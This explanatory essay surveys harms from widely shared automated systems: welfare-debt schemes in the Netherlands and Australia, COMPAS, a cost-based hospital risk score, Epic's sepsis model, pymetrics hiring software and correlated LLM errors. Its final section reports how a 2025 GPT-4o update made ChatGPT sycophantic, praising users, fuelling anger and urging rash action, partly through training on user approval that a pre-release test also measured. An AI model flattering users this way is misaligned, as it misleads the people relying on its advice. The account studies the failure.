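A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later did not mention that the law would have to change. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected that finding.

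By January 2017 people receiving the letters were complaining publicly, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. His office recommended improvements but did not declare the scheme unlawful. The commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in other cases. The government did not appeal or change the programme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn that someone had won.

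The department also corrected individual cases in a way that protected the general rule. After Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, it recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, kept her case going with help from a legal aid service. In November 2019, about five years after its own lawyers' warning, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

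Reuters (2025) reported that the commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three known suicides. Evidence from the inquiry led the claimants to seek more compensation. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million on top of the about A$112 million paid in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Reuters puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

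### Amsterdam's more careful model

While the national government was still compensating parents, Amsterdam tried to avoid the same mistakes in building Smart Check, a model meant to predict which welfare applications needed further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 with access to the model and its data. The city had chosen a type of model whose workings could be inspected by staff, used 15 characteristics, and left out nationality and gender. It also consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients, who opposed the project.

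The first version of the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The city changed how much weight the training examples carried, and the difference shrank in tests, at least by the measure of fairness it had chosen. But when the city tried the revised model on real applications for about three months in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city dropped the model, which had also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding problems.

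Careful design did not produce a fair or useful model, but the pilot limited the damage to a few months of applications. Amsterdam had decided in advance what it would measure and was willing to stop when the results were poor. The finance ministry acknowledged in 2021 that the tax office had evaluated how its own model worked technically and its financial yield, but had not thought enough about the model's purpose or overall results. Dienst Toeslagen has since moved closer to Amsterdam's approach. By December 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit before deciding whether to use it regularly.

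### Why correction came late

Most of the harm in both countries was the sum of harms to individuals, because the governments sent severe demands to a great many people. The demands were hard to escape because the same error applied to everyone, and nobody could choose a different tax office. The courts should have provided an independent second opinion, and some lower Dutch courts did. But once the Council of State had endorsed the tax office's reading, the courts repeated the tax office's mistake on appeal.

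Neither country came near a catastrophe. Elections continued, and the Venice Commission still considered the Netherlands a well-functioning state with strong democratic institutions. Courts, reporters and elected politicians forced agencies that had ignored their own lawyers to change. This is good evidence that a society can recover from a large automated error, and it counts against the idea that such errors must keep growing.

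The slow recovery is less reassuring, because the mistakes were so visible. Each victim received a letter stating a sum of money, which they could check against the law and their own records. Even so, the Dutch policy lasted ten years after the government's lawyers advised against it. A person whose feed has gradually changed their opinions gets no notice of the change and has no correct answer to check it against. The people who forced the corrections also did not depend on the systems they were criticizing. If judges and reporters relied on similar software to decide which complaints deserved attention, the same error might be much harder to expose.

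Compensation has taken years longer than stopping the errors did. The Dutch government hopes to finish paying compensation in 2027, eight years after the Council of State reversed its position, with a budget approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In Australia, standard payments from the new settlement are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

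## Risk scores in courts and hospitals

Unlike the Dutch parents, who received letters, a hospital patient whose risk score is slightly too low for extra nursing never learns what they missed. The errors in three widely used American scores became public because people outside the companies that sold them obtained the data and compared the scores with later outcomes.

### COMPAS and two kinds of equal treatment

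COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered its questionnaire when they entered jail, and the program gave each of them a score from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and looked up which people the police had arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person will reoffend. In the table, "flagged" means a score of 5 or more.

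| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false alarm rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected this. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that ProPublica's statistics ignored the two groups' different rates of reoffending, and that the scores were equally accurate for both. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of flagged defendants of either race reoffended, but stood by its finding about those who were wrongly flagged.

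Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal errors follow from the equal precision. If p is the proportion of a group that reoffends, and the catch rate is the proportion of reoffenders whom the score flags, then:

False alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × catch rate

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In both groups, a risk score flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend.

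| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged by mistake | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Someone in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. To lower group A's false alarm rate to 7.5% while still flagging 350 reoffenders, the score could wrongly flag only about 38 people in that group. But then about 90% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 70% in group B, so a judge could no longer treat a flag as meaning the same thing for everyone.

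Equal precision and equal error rates can't both hold here, and better software would not change that unless it never flagged anyone wrongly. An instruction to make the score fair is therefore incomplete until someone chooses which kind of equality matters more. A county that buys COMPAS without choosing leaves the decision to the vendor. Judges working without a score face the same trade-off, but it is harder to see because they don't write down a number for each defendant.

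Both sides also used new arrests as a proxy for reoffending, with ProPublica following the vendor's own definition. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally precisely for both groups could still predict crimes less precisely for one of them.

Later work found other problems with both ProPublica's analysis and COMPAS. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the data sets ProPublica had built to measure reoffending within two years. The percentages for Broward County are therefore less certain than they look, though the two kinds of fairness still conflict whenever reoffending rates differ between groups. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct part of the secret COMPAS formula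 from public records. It disputes some of ProPublica's claims about the formula and suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated, which defendants can hardly check while the formula is secret.

ProPublica's comparison of men and women showed that the scores also failed the vendor's own test, which requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. About 61% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women rated high-risk. The vendor, Northpointe, sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

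### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. It covered 70 million patients a year, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study from SCAN Health Plan. Industry estimates put the total for all such tools at up to 200 million.

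The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. For the rest of the top 45%, the software prompted the family doctor to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, a combination of records that outsiders rarely get. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

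The software did not use race, and it predicted cost well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because this difference in spending always ran in the same direction, predicting cost more accurately would not have removed it.

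"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated that Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, and would have made up 46.5% if the software had treated equally sick patients equally. The second figure is an upper estimate of what a repair could achieve, because it comes from swapping patients according to how sick they turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in what they predicted.

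| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The new top group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, but the programme was meant for sick people.

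When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then used existing data to test a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they had not yet released the improved version but hoped to.

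Cost was also the industry's usual prediction target. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used products and judged them all on how well they predicted cost. A hospital that switched vendors would probably have ended up with the same error, because competing products shared it.

### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

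Researchers usually judge such a model by the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. By a similar measure, ProPublica had found 0.64 for COMPAS.

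The Michigan hospital used an alert level within the range Epic suggested. At that level, the model caught a third of the 2,552 sepsis cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, so it missed about 1,700. It also raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference to Epic's choice of what to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize and when. Its inputs even included antibiotic orders. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition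 of sepsis was of little clinical use.

A later test supported this explanation. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers gave the model only the data recorded before a patient with sepsis had received any tests or treatment, it did no better than chance, and even an accurate warning is of little use once the doctor already suspects sepsis.

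Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports figures from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the original model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker.

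Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the new version. The table gives the lowest and highest results when each version's alert level was set to catch 60% of cases.

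| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Alerted patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site. In the cases it caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, depending on the site. But staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became ill in their first hour, before a blood count had provided the data the model needed. The researchers did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

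### When a score changes the evidence about itself

Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the alerts may have affected the study's results. They counted a patient as having sepsis if an organ was failing and a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics for a suspected infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so if the organ is failing for some other reason, a false alarm counts as a correct prediction. They doubt this happened often, because recorded sepsis did not increase after the change of version, and because the old version had already been sending alerts.

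A cleaner test would have run both versions without showing anyone the alerts. The researchers considered this, but the hospitals depended on the model for patient care and could not turn it off. This is a small example of lost resilience, because it becomes harder to find out how good a score is as a hospital relies on it more.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the best-known analysis of this kind of feedback, models crime records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

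Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to the red district and an 11% chance in the black one. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend 52% of their time in the black district. But the urn gains black balls slightly faster, so the black district gets more visits, which add still more black balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that the police end up sending every patrol there. If the two districts have equal crime, the split settles at a random point that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the police never learn that the crime rates are the same.

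These results assume that the police learn of crimes only by finding them. But residents also report crimes, including where no officer is on patrol. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the feedback without removing it. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight in the example above, their formula puts 54% of patrols in the black district, close to the correct 52%. Independent information can therefore reduce a runaway loop to a small distortion. The formula, however, relies on the optimistic assumption that residents report crime equally well everywhere. In a simulation of PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used, the feedback persisted even with many reported crimes.

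To cancel out the effect of extra patrols, the paper also proposes discarding some of the crimes they find before updating the records. If patrols visit a district 90% of the time, the police would discard 90% of the crimes they find there. In the simulations, this moved the predictions towards the true crime rates. The paper's results all come from theory and simulation, partly based on drug crime data from Oakland, so they show how a runaway feedback loop could arise, but they don't measure how often this has happened.

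Court scores have a related gap in their data. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, nobody can find out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. High-scoring defendants whom judges release may be unusual, for example because they had a job or a family to return to. A vendor that retrains its model only on them could get wrong predictions for everyone else.

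### Did people correct the scores?

None of the three scores determined the final decision alone, so a judge or doctor could in principle have corrected for its errors. Obermeyer and colleagues knew which patients had entered the programme, so they could check whether doctors did this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9%. Although the doctors had the patients' medical records, they corrected very little of the bias.

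The other two cases provide less evidence about human correction. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, not with judges' rulings, so its figures don't show how many people went to jail because of a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how far ahead of clinicians the alerts came, but not how often clinicians dismissed them. Even at the best site, about three in four alerts were wrong, so it is reasonable to dismiss most of them. But staff who get used to doing so may also dismiss a correct one.

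It's also not obvious that people do better without scores. A 2018 study in *Science Advances* found that people with no legal training, recruited online, predicted reoffending from short descriptions of defendants about as accurately as COMPAS did. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 inputs the study attributed to COMPAS play no part in the risk score. Even if so, that doesn't change how often the scores were right. The study reflects poorly on COMPAS, but it gives no reason to think that unaided judges would be more accurate. In hospitals, the second Epic model detected many cases before clinicians did. The bias in the cost software came from people's decisions, which had led to less spending on Black patients.

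The software changed how that bias spread. Doctors vary, so a patient neglected by one may find a better one. A patient whose score is too low because of the cost proxy may get a similar score at the next hospital, much as a job applicant can meet the same screening software at several employers. There is little evidence that the errors in the three scores grew over time. The errors added up across a great many people, and they were hard to escape because institutions shared them. The feedback is plausible, but nobody has shown outside simulations that it is large.

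Changing what a shared model predicts can also help patients at every hospital that uses it, and is much easier than getting the same result by retraining thousands of doctors. But the hospitals have to install the change. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model. More than 100 organizations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released the replacement.

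## Hiring software: one vendor's errors across many employers

Employers that buy the same screening software can share its errors. Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If the employers decide independently, about 3% of the people who apply to all five are rejected by every one. If all five use the same score and cutoff, 50% are rejected by every one.

Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to measure where, using records from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

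### How pymetrics scores applicants

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics also collects game results from at least 50 people who already do the job, and trains a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and applicants who score above 0.5 get a "recommend". The score therefore measures resemblance to current employees as a proxy for being good at the job. A position attracts 2,404 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that a recruiter will rarely look at anyone without a recommendation.

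The employers shared less than those in the example above. Most had their own models, and although 42 models served more than one employer, very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies. But all the models relied on the same games. The vendor also reuses each person's results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once may have those low scores counted in every application during that time.

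### Rejection from every position

The study's main measure is the proportion of people whom the software recommended for none of the positions they applied to. The researchers compared it with a baseline showing what would happen if the decisions were independent. For one applicant, the baseline is the product of the rejection rates at the positions they chose:

Baseline = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If decisions are independent, someone who applies to three positions that reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants has a 12% chance of being rejected by all three. Averaging this chance over all applicants gives the expected rate of people rejected everywhere they apply.

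Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Both rates were above the baseline, as were the rates for every other number of applications. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected half its applicants, the rates would be about 6% and 0.1%. The 4% figure has attracted the most attention, but it represents only about 20 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure represents about 3,600 people. In the data, 84% of people applied to only one position.

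Bommasani and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies used a mixture of human and automated screening. The proportion of applicants who heard from nobody was close to the baseline. With two applications, for example, it was 58.2%, against an expected 57.7%.

The contrast suggests that the shared vendor made the difference, but differences among the applicants could also explain it. The economists designed their applications to be about equally attractive, while real applicants vary. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper on the same question, notes that hiring managers at different companies often agreed with one another before they had algorithms.

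Such agreement can have a large effect. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and each employer rejects 20% of the strong applicants and 80% of the rest. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants overall. If five employers judge every application separately, about 16% of applicants are rejected by all five, more than five times the 3% in the opening example, even though the employers share nothing. This could explain some of the extra rejections in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues showed that the rejections were shared, but they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well.

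The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people. Each got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%. Many of those models would be for jobs the person didn't want or couldn't reach, so the researchers simulated people applying only to positions linked to their real choices through other applicants. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

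### What pooled audits hide

American regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to decide when a hiring process deserves scrutiny. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning sign if the difference is too large to be chance. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test.

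The rule is meant for one job at a time, however, and a vendor's pooled figures combine thousands of decisions by unconnected employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 100 applicants from each group for each job, it might look like this:

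| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined figures look perfectly fair, even though both jobs fail the test and Black applicants are at a disadvantage in finance.

When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants and 5.3% failed for Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications and 14.74% of Asian applicants'. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced. Only four positions failed for white applicants, so failures were less evenly spread across groups than the table suggests. The pooled figures mostly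 hid the problem because they combined the failing positions with a much larger number that passed.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 had done so, so they think they undercounted the affected positions. Failing the four-fifths rule can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may show that the test serves a real business need.

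Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that the researchers do not know what caused the disparities. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, suggests that the way people play the games may act as a proxy for race, and that models trained on a company's current staff may copy an undiverse workforce. She points out that risk aversion means something different to a person living near the poverty line. The disparities appeared even though the vendor had tried to remove bias from every model during training.

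The software had also passed its audits. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software, and BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers pymetrics applications from 2022, the last year of the study. It reports pooled ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and an overall "PASS". An employer that read this would have had little reason to look further. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city appears to tell auditors, in its guidance, to pool the data.

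The vendor does not seem to have replied publicly. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The closest thing to a defence is pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which predates the study. In it, the company calls its assessments fair, citing an audit of 2024 data in which Black applicants had the highest recommendation rate of any large group, at 59%. The models may have improved since 2022, but these figures are also pooled, so they don't settle the question.

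Other vendors may have better or worse records. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because it volunteered its data, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same. Their results also come from games, and software that reads CVs may behave differently.

### Can a better algorithm lead to worse hiring?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that shared software can make hiring worse overall even when it judges candidates better than recruiters do. In the paper's model, employers take turns hiring the highest-ranked candidate who remains. Each employer uses either its own ranking or a more accurate one shared by every employer that buys it.

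In a simplified version, one applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Two employers hire one person each, and a coin toss decides who picks first. An employer relying on its own judgement ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, while the software does so 70% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put this applicant first puts them too low to be hired.

| | Each employer's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant | Chance that one of them does |
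|---|---|---|
| Neither buys the software | 37.5% | 75% |
| One buys it | 52.5% with it, 32.5% without | 85% |
| Both buy it | 35% | 70% |

Each employer does better by buying the software, whatever the other does. If the other relies on its own judgement, buying the software raises an employer's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 37.5% to 52.5%. If the other has already bought it, the chance rises from 32.5% to 35%. So both buy it, and each ends up with a 35% chance, down from 37.5% when both used their own judgement. When the software misses the outstanding applicant, neither employer is using its own judgement any more, so neither can correct the mistake.

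This depends on how accurate the software is. If it were right 80% of the time, each employer's chance when both used it would be 40%, and they would do better sharing it than having none. So the theory shows that a more accurate shared algorithm can make hiring worse, but not that it usually does.

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg later modelled a whole job market, in which applicants also have preferences and many employers compete for them. They too found that a shared algorithm tends to select less suitable people. But it gives more applicants their first choice of job, because someone whom every employer ranks highly can choose among them. It also reduces the advantage of sending many applications, because each one receives the same score, whereas independent judgements would give the applicant another chance to get lucky.

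In a market model, employers with jobs to fill move down their lists when their preferred candidates go elsewhere. If 100 people apply for 60 jobs and the employers fill all of them, 40 people go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though the five-employer example might suggest otherwise. Sharing mainly changes who those 40 are, and whether the same people are among them next time.

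### Changing vendor

An employer that distrusts its screening software can buy another product, and an applicant can try companies that use a different one. Either move helps only if the other product makes different mistakes, which is becoming less certain as vendors build on large language models, many of which are trained on similar data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

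Some of the agreement had an obvious explanation, such as the two models belonging to the same family. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. An employer that replaces a mediocre product with a leading one may therefore get fewer errors, but share more of them with other employers using leading products.

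Asking several models and taking a vote doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

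None of these percentages measures how often two hiring products would wrongly reject the same person. Unlike the answer to a test question, the right decision about an applicant depends on the job, and vendors adapt their models to each client. Kim and colleagues also tested 20 models on rating CVs, and the models' errors were correlated there too. An employer can check for overlap by running its old and new products on the same applications and seeing whom both reject. Bana suggests finding out whether the rejections are mistakes by letting a random sample of applicants past the software and tracking how they do. Otherwise, the employer doesn't learn how the people it screened out would have done, just as a court doesn't learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

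### How far this is from catastrophe

The evidence so far suggests that shared screening makes a run of rejections more likely but not inevitable. Every applicant in the simulation received at least one recommendation, and people also find work through acquaintances, small firms and employers that use other tools. The racial disparities are better established than the shared errors, and they put many people at a disadvantage in particular jobs.

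The market is concentrated enough for this to get worse. By May 2023, more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. If a few similar models screened nearly all applications, a person they misjudged could spend years applying without reaching a human.

Two kinds of feedback could then make the exclusion last. Employers are less likely to interview people who have been out of work for a long time, so early rejections could lead to later ones. And if a company trains its next model on employees the last model selected, the new model may reject the same kinds of people. Bommasani and colleagues did not track whether applicants found work, so they could not measure either effect.

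Even if this kind of exclusion lasted, it would be a grave injustice to a minority while the economy carried on. For the harm to spread to the whole society, the software would have to select so badly that hospitals, power companies and governments could no longer find competent staff, or exclude so many people that public order suffered. Employers would notice unfilled jobs and incompetent recruits much sooner than good applicants they never met, so their self-interest protects society better than it protects individual applicants.

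Applicants have to rely more on the courts. HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* describes a large class action accusing the software company Workday of discriminating against some job seekers. It also describes a lawsuit alleging that Eightfold AI acts like a credit agency without giving people the protections consumer law requires. A rejected applicant sees only a series of rejection emails, but a court can order a vendor to hand over the records that connect them.

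## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The hiring vendor pymetrics builds a separate model for most of its clients, whereas OpenAI gave the same default personality to all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. A change to that personality could reach a very large number of them within two days. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened, though it is the company's account of its own mistake.

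### How users' approval entered the training

A chatbot model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. In OpenAI's process, it then learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals with different weights, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

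The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to rate an answer before they know whether its advice was any good, and they sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

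The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell hand-painted umbrellas. In answer A, ChatGPT asks about savings and customers. In answer B, it calls the plan brilliant and tells the user to resign tomorrow. Using invented numbers, suppose the original scoring puts A ahead by 0.30 points and each of three changes moves the balance 0.12 points towards B.

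| Changes included | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Any one | 0.18 |
| Any two | 0.06 |
| All three | −0.06 |

An engineer who tested each change alone would see A win every time. With all three changes together, B wins by a small margin. Training rewards the winner repeatedly, so a small margin can produce a strong tendency.

User ratings probably did not create the tendency to flatter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published every stage. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This fits OpenAI's account of a signal that had held flattery back, since a signal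 can only restrain a tendency that already exists. It also means that developers who choose the example answers share responsibility with the users who reward flattery. However, none of the three models learned from ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, so those ratings may still have contributed to the flattery in the April update.

### What each check was built to see

OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a release.

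| Check | What it was built to see | What happened in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of test questions | Skill at mathematics, coding and chat, plus personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Problems that automated tests miss, such as an unhelpful or disrespectful manner | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
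| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and also answers about suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no warning |
| A/B tests on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The expert testers came closest to the problem, but they were more concerned about the model's tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

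The A/B test had a more basic weakness because it counted thumbs ratings, which the update had also introduced as a training reward. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved. To detect the mismatch, OpenAI needed a measure it had not used in training, and the testers' impressions were the closest it had.

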